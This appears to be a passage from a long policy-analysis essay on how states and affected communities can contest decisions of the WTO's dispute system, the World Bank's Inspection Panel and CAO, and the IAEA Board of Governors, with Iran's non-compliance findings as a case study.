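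Busch and Reinhardt (2003) found in *Developing Countries and General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade/World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement* that rich complainants obtained full concessions in 40 percent of their cases under the old GATT system, and developing countries in 36 percent. Under the WTO, which is a more legal system, the figures rose to 74 percent and 50 percent, so rich countries gained much more. Busch and Reinhardt traced much of the gap to early settlement. A respondent is more likely to give way during consultations if its opponent is well prepared and plainly ready to continue the case, and preparing a case well takes experienced lawyers.

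*Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (2009), a later study by Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, measured legal capacity directly by surveying WTO members' delegations about their staff and experience. Earlier researchers had mostly used national income as a stand-in, but income also measures power, so the survey made it easier to tell the two apart. In disputes over anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices, legal capacity mattered at least as much as market power. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge duties and less likely to face them in the first place. Exporters may therefore benefit from their government's lawyers even when no case is filed, as republicans would expect of a credible power to contest.

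A group of governments set up the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva in 2001 to fill this gap. The Centre is independent of the WTO. It gives free legal advice to its developing-country members and to all least developed countries, and represents them in disputes at reduced rates. It helped Bangladesh in a dispute with India, and Peru in a dispute with the European Union. Bangladesh's case shows that such help can enable a country with few lawyers of its own to pursue a good complaint.

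Legal fees are only part of the cost of a dispute. Antigua also had to pay a consultant to estimate how much its own gambling industry earned, and it could not break down its services trade by country and sector. The arbitrators thought it unreasonable to expect such statistics from a country of its size. An adviser in Geneva also cannot make retaliation more effective or protect a government from losing aid. The studies support funding legal help, but a government with a lawyer and a strong case may still have good reasons not to bring it.

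### Appealing into the void

The WTO fills vacancies on its Appellate Body by consensus, so any one WTO member can block an appointment by objecting. Appointees served four-year terms, and the United States kept objecting as those terms ran out. Two terms ended in December 2019, and the last one ended a year later.

States can still appeal panel reports, but the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeals, so they stay pending forever. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. A state that loses before a panel can therefore "appeal into the void" and regain the veto that losing states had before 1995. The report then never becomes binding, the compliance period never starts, and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

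Smaller states also block rulings this way. In 2023 a panel found for Costa Rica in a dispute over the Dominican Republic's duties on steel bars. The Dominican Republic appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal, and Costa Rica had no further step to take. A large economy can threaten to retaliate. The European Union changed its law in 2021 so that it can do so when a losing state blocks a ruling, but few exporters would change their plans because Costa Rica made the same threat.

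Most members want the Appellate Body back. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. Some trade lawyers have argued that members could appoint judges by majority vote in the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial meetings. Members have not tried this, presumably because they fear the United States would leave or a majority would later outvote them on something else.

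The United States has also appealed to the Appellate Body while keeping it empty. In dispute DS623, a panel upheld Chinese claims against certain tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that subsidizes clean energy. The journalist D. Ravi Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time and, at the same meeting, appealed the panel's ruling to it. The American delegation said the panel had missed an opportunity to deal with China's non-market policies.

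The European Union has done the most to keep appeals alive, but it too has appealed a ruling to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. It lost to Indonesia in October 2025 over duties on stainless steel, and both sides appealed the following month. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to agree to a substitute for the Appellate Body. Indonesia had not agreed, so the appeals left the ruling without binding force.

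Some governments now postpone consideration of panel reports. China won a panel report against Türkiye over electric vehicles in July 2026, and in November the two asked for a further delay before the other members considered it. The delay gives them time to negotiate, but China knows that Türkiye can still block the report by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal. A panel win therefore gives a government less leverage in such talks than it did when the dispute process could end in a binding ruling.

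### The American case against the Appellate Body

American objections to the Appellate Body are older than the Trump administration. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member because it disagreed with that member's rulings. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) sets out the objections most fully. Some are procedural, such as that the Appellate Body often missed its ninety-day deadline for decisions and that members kept hearing appeals after their terms had ended.

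The more serious complaint is that the judges made law. WTO rules forbid them to add to members' obligations or reduce their rights. The United States told members in October 2026 that it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. One of the longest disputes was over "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. Suppose a company sells a chair at home for $100, and sells one in the United States for $90 and another for $110. On average, it is not selling more cheaply abroad. American officials counted the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, which left $10 of dumping to tax. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method. The United States replied that negotiators had never agreed to ban it, and that the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading of the text if more than one reading is permissible.

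The gambling case looks similar from the United States' point of view. Judges read a phrase in its list of commitments as requiring it to open a market that it said it had never intended to open. Their reading may well have been correct, since other governments were entitled to rely on what the list said. But a government that believes an international court has misread its promises has a grievance that republicans should take seriously.

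That grievance is worse at the WTO than in a national system. A parliament that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can amend the statute. Changing WTO rules in practice takes the agreement of all 166 members, including those that benefited from the ruling, so members had no practical way to correct the mistakes of the Appellate Body, which reviewed panels' rulings.

Many governments accept part of this. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision restating the ninety-day limit and declaring that past rulings were not binding precedent. The United States rejected it, arguing that both points were already in the rules and the judges had ignored them. That is a fair reason to want stronger limits, but a weaker one for leaving every seat empty, because states that had nothing to do with zeroing also lost their appeals. The blockade also showed that access to appeals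 had never been secure.

### A substitute for those who join

WTO rules allow any two members to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. In 2020 the European Union and a group of other members used this rule to create their own substitute for WTO appeals, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants promise to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another, and not to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

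When the panel has finished its report, the side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work before the report goes to the full membership. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten then hear the appeal, normally within ninety days. The parties have agreed beforehand that the award is final. The Dispute Settlement Body does not have to adopt the award, so the United States cannot block it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can seek permission to retaliate through the usual WTO process.

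By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 states. China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom belonged, as did smaller states such as Costa Rica, Iceland and Benin. The United States, India, Indonesia and Antigua did not. Its first two awards, in 2022 and 2025, came in disputes that the European Union had brought against Colombia over duties on frozen fries and against China over patent lawsuits. Participants have used it little, but the promise may also help in disputes that never reach an appeal, because a participant that loses before a panel cannot simply block the ruling.

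The MPIA cannot bind outsiders because its authority comes entirely from its participants' consent. Costa Rica was a member when the Dominican Republic appealed into the void, but the Dominican Republic was not, so membership did not protect Costa Rica. An outsider may agree to arbitrate a particular appeal, as Türkiye did with the European Union in 2022 in a dispute about medicines, but it can also wait to see who wins before deciding. Joining does not help a small state with a complaint against the United States unless the United States joins too.

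Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, hope that the MPIA will eventually cover the whole WTO membership. They expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years and argue that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals. The reform talks have moved slowly. According to Kanth (2026), in *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*, the Guatemalan government called home Marco Molina, the diplomat who had been leading the talks informally, in February 2024, allegedly after American pressure. In May 2026 the United States said that members should first consider whether a reformed system was viable. A General Council meeting in October ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

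One idea members discussed that month was to make panel reports final. A state that lost because of a panel's mistake would then have no way to correct it, and members would permanently lose their only way to contest an act of the WTO's own system. But a small state that won would have a binding ruling, which Costa Rica did not get in its dispute with the Dominican Republic.

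## What does the World Bank Inspection Panel offer, and to whom?

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads and dams. Unlike the WTO, it can itself face a complaint. Its three-member Inspection Panel hears complaints from people affected by a project, but not from the government that borrowed the money.

### The dam that led to the Panel

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. At least 100,000 people lived on land that the reservoir would flood. Many of them joined a protest movement, Narmada Bachao Andolan, and in 1991 the Bank asked a team of outsiders to review the project. The team reported in 1992 that the Bank and India had gone ahead without the workable resettlement plan that the Bank's policies required. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993 and kept building the dam.

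The villagers had the Bank's rules on their side but no way to make its staff follow them. Members of the US Congress threatened to withhold money from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries unless it set up an independent complaints body, and the Bank's Board created the Panel that September. In IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who helped set up the Panel, call it the first body of its kind at any international organization. Several member states and the Bank's own management never fully accepted it, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).

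### From complaint to action plan

Any two people in the borrowing country with a shared concern can file a complaint, or a local organization can do it for them. They do not need a lawyer. They have to show that a Bank-financed project has harmed them or is likely to, and that the Bank's failure to follow its policies may be the cause. They must also have raised the problem with Bank staff first.

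The Panel asks the Bank's management for a reply and then recommends for or against an investigation, which the Board must authorize. Since 1999 the Board's practice has been to authorize recommended investigations without debating the merits, but the rule still leaves the final decision to directors whom governments appoint or elect. A World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) described the Panel's tests for admitting a complaint as more complex and restrictive than those at comparable development banks.

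Once the Board has authorized an investigation, the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service offers the complainants and the borrower a chance to settle. If both agree to try, they have a year, or eighteen months at most. If they don't settle, the Panel investigates and reports on whether the Bank followed its policies and whether any failure contributed to the harm. Management then responds with an action plan, including steps it has agreed with the borrower, and the Board decides whether to approve it.

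In December 2014, for example, people living along a road that Uganda was rebuilding with Bank money complained to the Panel about damaged homes, poor compensation for land, and road workers who sexually abused girls, some of whom became pregnant. A second community complained in 2015. The Bank suspended its payments that October and cancelled its funding in December, while the Panel was still investigating. In 2016 the Panel found that Bank staff had not properly assessed the risks of bringing a large workforce into a poor rural area, and had supervised the project badly. Management's action plan included help for the girls, and the Bank later tightened its checks for sexual violence on other projects. Bradlow and Hunter count the case as a success.

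The Panel itself did not stop the road project, because it has no power to stop projects or order compensation. It also cannot recommend how to repair the harm it finds, though the task force noted that its counterparts at other development banks can. The staff whose failures the Panel has described therefore draft the remedy, and the Panel checks only in some cases whether they carried it out.

By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to IPS. That is about six a year, and only a minority led to a full investigation. In the 2026 financial year it had ten open cases and a budget of $5.4 million. These numbers are a poor measure of how many people Bank projects harm. The task force found that affected people often do not know the Panel exists, or even that the Bank is paying for the project, and borrowers have no duty to tell them about the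 Panel. The Bank's internal grievance office, which management runs, handles hundreds of complaints a year.

### Why a government cannot use it

Uganda's government lost its funding for a road partway through construction. In August 2016 the Bank also stopped new lending to the country while it reviewed its projects there. The government shared the blame, since its own roads agency was responsible for the contractor. But even if the government had thought the Bank was punishing it for failures that were mostly the Bank's, it could not have complained to the Panel, because a borrower has no standing there.

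A government's one route to the Panel is through a member of the Bank's Board, who may ask for an investigation in special cases of serious alleged violations. But the Board has only 25 directors, and Uganda shares its director with about twenty other African countries. Even if the director agreed to ask, the Panel would look at whether the Bank had followed its policies, and the government's grievance may be about something else, such as the terms of a loan.

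The Bank's loan agreements allow a borrower to take a dispute about the agreement to arbitration, but no government is known to have done so. A finance minister who hopes for another loan has a reason not to start a case, and borrowers usually have more to gain from talking privately with the Bank's country director. Villagers can get a public investigation of the Bank's conduct, but their government has only an untested arbitration clause and whatever influence it can find in Washington.

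### The fight over the 2020 reforms

The Panel formally judges only the Bank. But governments build the roads and move the villagers, so a report on how badly the Bank supervised a project will describe what the government did wrong. The report may also delay the work, and the action plan may require the government to spend money it had not budgeted.

Borrowing countries have used their influence to limit the Panel's investigations. The Panel needs a country's consent to visit, for example. In 1997, when people living near power plants in India complained, India objected to a full investigation, and the Board allowed the Panel only to study the case from Washington.

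The same conflict held up the Panel's reform. A committee of the Board began reviewing the Panel in 2017. *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* (Edwards, 2020) says that many American and European directors wanted to strengthen it, while some borrowers that had faced investigations, such as India, reportedly resisted. The Board reached a compromise in March 2020. For new projects, the compromise extended the deadline for complaints from the loan's closing to fifteen months afterward. It let the Panel check whether management had carried out its action plans, but only in complex or risky cases and with the Board's approval. It also created the Dispute Resolution Service, under a new official who would also run the Panel's administration. Hunter, quoted by Edwards, worried that this official's role in the Panel's budget and staffing could interfere with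 its work.

Borrowers have a fair complaint. The United States and the rich European countries that pushed for a stronger Panel do not borrow from the Bank, so they can vote for scrutiny they will never face. The Panel also exists partly because of a threat by the US Congress. The Indian or Ugandan government may reasonably ask why it should answer to outsiders for how it treats its own citizens when the US government does not.

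But the people along the Ugandan road were Ugandans, and their government had failed to protect them. India's government had also failed to protect people in the Narmada valley. A government that wants a dam is a poor judge of whether the people whose homes it would flood have a good case. In republican terms, the villagers were subject to a decision that their government and the Bank had made together, and the Panel gave them some editorial control over the Bank's part in it. Letting borrowers veto complaints would take away that control in the cases where people need it most.

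The case for the Panel holds despite the borrowers' objection, but the objection does show that governments also need a way to contest what the Bank does to them. Giving them one would not require weakening their citizens' recourse to the Panel.

### Suing instead: Jam v. IFC

The Panel does not cover the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. Since 1999, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), a separate office with its own staff, has handled complaints about the environmental and social effects of IFC's investments. Unlike the Panel, the CAO can recommend remedies.

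In 2008 IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on India's west coast. Fishing families complained that the plant was damaging their catch and their water. CAO reported in 2013 that IFC had not properly considered the risks to them. IFC's management disputed most of this and did little. Bradlow and Hunter cite the case as an example of a failure in the system.

Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman, and others from the area sued IFC in 2015 in Washington, where it has its headquarters. Their case depended on a 1945 American law that gives international organizations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in American courts over some commercial activities. IFC argued that the law had fixed its immunity at the 1945 level. In February 2019 the Supreme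 Court ruled against it by seven votes to one, holding that an organization's immunity changes along with that of foreign governments.

The case then went back to the lower courts to decide whether Jam could sue under the exception for commercial activities, which requires a sufficient connection to the United States. The plaintiffs said their claim met this requirement because IFC had approved and supervised the loan from Washington. A district court in 2020 and an appeals court in 2021 disagreed, holding that the core of the claim was the harm the plant had done in India. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to take the case again, and no court decided whether IFC had wronged the fishing families.

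The 2019 ruling still stands, and it might help someone who has a commercial dispute with IFC over something that happened in the United States. It does very little for people living near a project abroad, who are the most likely to be harmed.

The Bank has long relied on the Panel and CAO to justify its immunity. The task force listed support for the institutions' legal immunities among the benefits of such bodies. Two staff members of Accountability Counsel, a group that helps communities file complaints, go further in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (2026), arguing that without independent complaints bodies these institutions would have no legitimate claim to immunity. The Mundra families had a finding in their favour from the internal channel but still got no hearing on the merits in court, so if complaints bodies are meant to justify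 immunity, the arrangement served these families badly.

### The merger of 2026

On 8 June 2026 the Boards of the World Bank Group voted to merge the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. One director general will lead it and report directly to the Boards. The World Bank Group (2026) said that the merger would simplify the process for complainants and reduce fragmentation. It also promised "non-regression", meaning that the new rules, which did not yet exist, should not weaken existing protections.

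There were practical reasons to merge. The Group had already combined the staff who manage environmental and social risks in its public and private lending, and more of its projects now mix the two. At the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, for example, the Dispute Resolution Service, CAO and the African Development Bank's complaints body had to mediate together, each under its own rules. For a planned dam in Bhutan, the Board chose the Panel and left CAO out. But the task force found no crisis in any of the existing bodies, so the Boards were under no pressure to hurry.

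Whether complainants gain will depend mostly on which body's rules are adopted. CAO's entry requirements are easier to meet than the Panel's, and it had 46 open cases in the 2026 financial year, against 14 for the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service combined. People with complaints about government projects will be better off if CAO's rules apply to everyone, but people with complaints about private projects will lose a good deal if the Panel's do. In comments on the task force's draft, CAO (2026) asked for "upward" harmonization and warned that changing the structure and the rules together could cause backlogs. The Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance* was more hopeful, arguing that a good policy could make the system more accessible and effective.

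Critics worried more about independence. Bradlow and Hunter had wanted to keep a three-member panel for investigations, because three people can resist management pressure better than one. Five campaign groups made a similar appeal in Urgewald's *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026) and asked the Board to take another year, though they cared less about the number of members than about keeping investigations independent. The Boards went ahead anyway. They published the task force's final report only after the vote, as the Bretton Woods Project pointed out. The following week, Accountability Counsel and 59 other groups asked for an open selection of the new head, in *60 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group to Commit* (2026).

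### The Board overrules its watchdog

Two weeks after the merger vote, IFC's Board gave the critics a stronger argument than any they had made. In 2022 CAO had received a complaint on behalf of 18 Cambodians who said they had lost land and gone hungry while trying to repay small-loan companies that IFC financed. IFC's management tried to stop the case in 2023, arguing that it fell outside CAO's mandate, but then withdrew the objection, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). In October 2025 CAO sent the Board a 142-page report, which concluded that IFC had broken its own sustainability policy and that this had harmed borrowers.

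Management replied that the policy did not apply because it covered what borrowers did with their loans, while separate consumer protection principles covered how companies made the loans and collected the debts. CAO rejected this reading (Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope*, 2026). The IFC Board sided with management, declaring in a statement on 24 June that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC 2026), but it approved a special plan to address the harm to the 18 complainants. IFC would hire a facilitator to help them renegotiate their debts, for instance through lower interest or later repayment.

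CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day. In July the Board ordered CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance, from Cambodia and Rwanda, and to take no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) published the full list of instructions, including one to ask 11 more Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help in place of an investigation.

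The 18 borrowers may get something useful out of this, perhaps more than many complainants get from a finding in their favour. The Board's reading of the policy is not absurd, since the Board approved the policy and a watchdog can misread its mandate just as a court can. But the Board also oversees the investments that CAO had criticized, so it was deciding what its own rules meant in a dispute about its own institution, as the IMF's Executive Board also does.

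Suspending the other cases is harder to defend, because nobody had yet heard them and so the complainants had not lost an argument about the policy. When the merger was announced, the World Bank Group promised that the merger would not affect any active or pending case. The suspension was a separate decision, so it did not strictly break that promise, but it showed how little the promise protected complainants if the Board disliked the subject of their complaint.

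In November the Group named Um Woo-chong, a former senior official of the Asian Development Bank, to lead the merged body from 18 January 2027, according to *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president* (Choi, 2026). He will be independent of management and report to the Boards, which can still treat his findings as IFC's Board treated CAO's.

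## How can a state challenge a decision of the IAEA Board?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not using civilian nuclear material to make bombs, and many proposals for an AI agency take it as their model. Its Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its inspection obligations. A government that disagrees can argue its case before the Board, but it cannot take the Board's most serious findings to a court or an arbitrator. Iran has contested such findings for two decades without an independent hearing.

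### How the Board reaches a finding

Of the IAEA's 180 members, 35 sit on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members, choosing states with the most advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, where every IAEA member has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. No state has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. The Board usually meets five times a year and supervises the Agency's inspections, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024).

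These inspections, and the accounting for nuclear material that goes with them, are called safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five members that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have no such duty, but their advanced technology gets them a seat on the Board every year, where they judge whether other states have met it.

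Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report any violation they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off the Agency's technical help, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's membership rights.

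The Statute does not define non-compliance, so the Board has a lot of discretion. By 2022 it had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* describes how different these cases were. In 1992, Romania's new government itself asked for an inspection because it suspected that the old regime had hidden some plutonium work, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council only for information.

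South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities, but the Board made no non-compliance finding against either. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) attributes their failures to causes such as poor training and weak regulators. But the law professor Daniel Joyner, in *IAEA Legal Standards*, agreed with a former IAEA official that the Board had handled such cases inconsistently. There may have been good reasons to treat Iran more severely than South Korea, but without a definition of non-compliance, a state can hardly show that the Board applied the wrong test.

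### Consultation, a hearing and arbitration

A state's right to contest a decision comes mainly from its safeguards agreement with the Agency. Agreements under the NPT follow a model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Three of the model's paragraphs deal with disputes.

- Paragraph 20: the state and the Agency must consult about any question of what the agreement means or how it applies, if either asks.
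- Paragraph 21: the state can ask the Board to consider such a question, and the Board must invite it to join the discussion. This matters most to states without a seat on the Board. They can speak but not vote.
- Paragraph 22: either side can take an unsettled dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both.

Each side names one arbitrator, and these two choose a third to chair the tribunal. If a side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not agreed on a chair within another 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The Agency therefore cannot block a case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, the way the United States blocked appeals at the WTO. Two of the three arbitrators must agree on a decision.

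This otherwise strong channel does not cover the disputes that matter most. Paragraph 22 excludes any dispute about a finding under paragraph 19, or about action the Board takes because of that finding. Paragraph 19 applies when the Board finds that the Agency's inspectors cannot rule out "diversion", which means using material for a bomb when the state has promised to keep it in peaceful use. The Board does not have to find that any diversion took place.

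A state can therefore go to arbitration if it thinks the Agency has leaked its industrial secrets, but not if the Board reports it to the Security Council because the Board cannot rule out a nuclear weapons programme.

The exclusion was deliberate. A committee of member states negotiated the model agreement over 82 sessions, according to the IAEA's bulletin. Fisher and Mayhew report that the negotiators debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion. The Agency's secretariat proposed excluding these disputes, and the member states agreed because they did not want arbitration to weaken the Agency's power to decide who had broken the rules.

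Carlson draws on a history of the negotiations to explain why paragraph 19 demands so little proof. The negotiators thought inspectors were unlikely ever to prove diversion, so a Board that needed proof could seldom act. They also wanted to protect states from findings over trivial matters. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance its inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. These requirements give the state procedural rights, but the Board itself decides whether it has respected them.

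Fisher and Mayhew found that neither the Agency nor any state had ever invoked the arbitration clause of a safeguards agreement, and there is no public record of anyone doing so since. They think both sides have reasons to avoid it, since the Agency would lose credibility if it lost a case and a losing state might look "petulant". Most disagreements may also be easier to settle quietly. But half a century without a case is weak evidence about whether the clause protects states, because they could not use it in the disputes where quiet talks had failed and the stakes were highest.

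A state could also invoke Article XVII of the Statute, which refers disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice if the parties cannot settle them by negotiation. At most, this allows one member to sue another, because the Court does not hear cases against organizations. The Board or the General Conference can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, for example on what non-compliance means, if the UN General Assembly authorizes it. But an accused state would first need a majority in the Board or the Conference, and the IAEA has never asked for an opinion.

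### Iran before the Board

Iran has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for reactors or, if taken further, material for bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) records that the Board found Iran non-compliant on 24 September 2005. The following February, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions, and that December the Board closed its consideration of Iran's past activities.

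A new dispute began in 2019 over traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The Board passed five resolutions demanding cooperation before making a new finding in June 2025.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran is non-compliant | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
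| June 2025 | Iran is non-compliant again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must give information and access without delay | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In its June 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It separately found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the Agency could not verify that nuclear material had not been diverted. Article 19 corresponds to paragraph 19 of the model agreement, so this second finding barred Iran from arbitration.

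In 2005 the Board relied on Article XII.C and did not mention Article 19, so Iran could have argued that the exclusion did not apply and that arbitrators could hear its case. Fisher and Mayhew think arbitration was impossible in all six cases up to 2022, because in each the Agency had been unable to rule out diversion. A tribunal might have agreed, but the exclusion refers to a finding by the Board, and in 2005 the Board had not explicitly made one. The 2025 wording left Iran much less room for this argument.

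Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States joined later that month. An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access came into force on 2 July, according to the EU (2025). Iran and the Agency then agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites.

In November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium and the damaged sites (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

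The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In June the Board repeated its Article 19 finding and demanded access "without delay" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Diplomats told the AP that one member did not vote because it was behind on its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*).

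### Iran's objections and the replies

Iran has argued its case in speeches to the Board and in notes that the Agency circulates to members. Its most basic objection is that a non-compliance finding needs credible and verifiable evidence of a breach. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), made this argument in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* and said that the Agency has never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of material.

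This misses the Board's finding that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the Agency could not rule out diversion. Carlson, writing three years before the finding, argued that a state's refusal to cooperate is itself a serious breach. He also thought a state that has failed to declare material must show that the failure was innocent. But he did not think the Board could treat every unexplained activity as diversion. He thought it would need enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. Many lawyers might accept that standard, but no one outside the Board can hold the Board to it.

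Iran also says the Board had already closed the matter. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna pointed out in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the Board had accepted a final assessment in 2015, and that the Agency had closed its questions about one site, Lavisan-Shian, in 2004. But the Board's finding was about Iran's lack of cooperation since 2019, and closing a file should not stop an inspector from asking about evidence that turns up later. Iran's objection to old allegations reappearing in the Director General's report is stronger, because a state needs to know when a question is settled.

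The same note accused the Agency of relying on fabricated documents from Israel, which is hostile to Iran and has not joined the NPT. Intelligence from an enemy deserves suspicion, but the evidence also included the uranium particles, which Iran attributed to sabotage. The Board did not find Iran's explanations technically credible.

Iran's complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss. Iran said that the Director General's report of 31 May 2025 contained several claims that the Agency had never raised with it, including one about containers of uranium gas at a site called Varamin. The Board made its finding twelve days after the report. When NORI complained of much the same thing at the Seabed Authority, it got a court order, but Iran had no court it could ask for one.

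The Agency may have a good reply, since it had been questioning Iran about some of these sites for years and the finding did not depend on every new detail in the report. An independent panel could have compared the correspondence with the report and established which claims were new, without deciding whether Iran once had a weapons programme.

Najafi also objected that wartime bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", and that the law of treaties lets a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform. The Agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. The governments behind the September resolution replied, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that Iran could not suspend or change its obligations on its own.

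Both sides are partly right. Inspectors cannot safely examine a site under bombardment, but that does not excuse what Iran failed to do before June 2025. Al-Monitor (2026) likewise separates the original finding, about the uranium traces, from the later standoff over access. Najafi's claim that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations is hard to reconcile with the Iranian law of July 2025.

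According to Carlson, the model agreement requires the state and the Agency to make other arrangements promptly when something like a major safety problem keeps inspectors out. Nobody had used this provision by 2022. It is less clear whether it covers war. In an Iranian account of the 1970 negotiations, published in Iran Daily, an Agency representative said that an article of the model did not officially cover wartime, but that in practice there was no alternative to reading it as if it did.

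This question might be suitable for arbitration. The blog post *safeguards in wartime situation* (2025) reported that the Iranian official Behrouz Kamalvandi pointed to paragraphs 20 to 22, and noted that Iran could ask for consultations or take the question to the Board. Iran is not known to have requested arbitration. If it did, the Agency would probably argue that the exclusion applies because the Agency's demands for access follow from the Article 19 finding. The arbitrators would then have to decide whether they could hear the case.

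### What the attacks changed

Iran blames the Board's decisions for the attacks. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, told members in June that the attackers had abused their votes to justify the war. There is no good evidence that the 2025 finding caused the first attack, since Israel attacked a day later and must have been preparing for much longer. But the finding gave Israel a useful argument for attacking, and no later ruling in Iran's favour could have undone the damage.

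The bombing also made it harder for Iran to clear itself. Before the war in June 2025, the Agency could check Iran's declared stockpile of enriched uranium. Since then it has been unable to verify about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran might be hiding some of it, or it might be under rubble. Either way, the Agency cannot rule out diversion, so the Board can keep repeating its Article 19 finding, and Iran still cannot take that finding to arbitration.

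The United States was a sponsor of the 2026 resolutions while it was at war with Iran. A Board member does not have to step aside in that situation, although a judge would. A state can therefore have a military enemy among those judging it, with no outsider to check the result. This does not make the resolutions wrong, since many governments that were not at war with Iran also voted for them, and Iran had given the inspectors good reason to complain.

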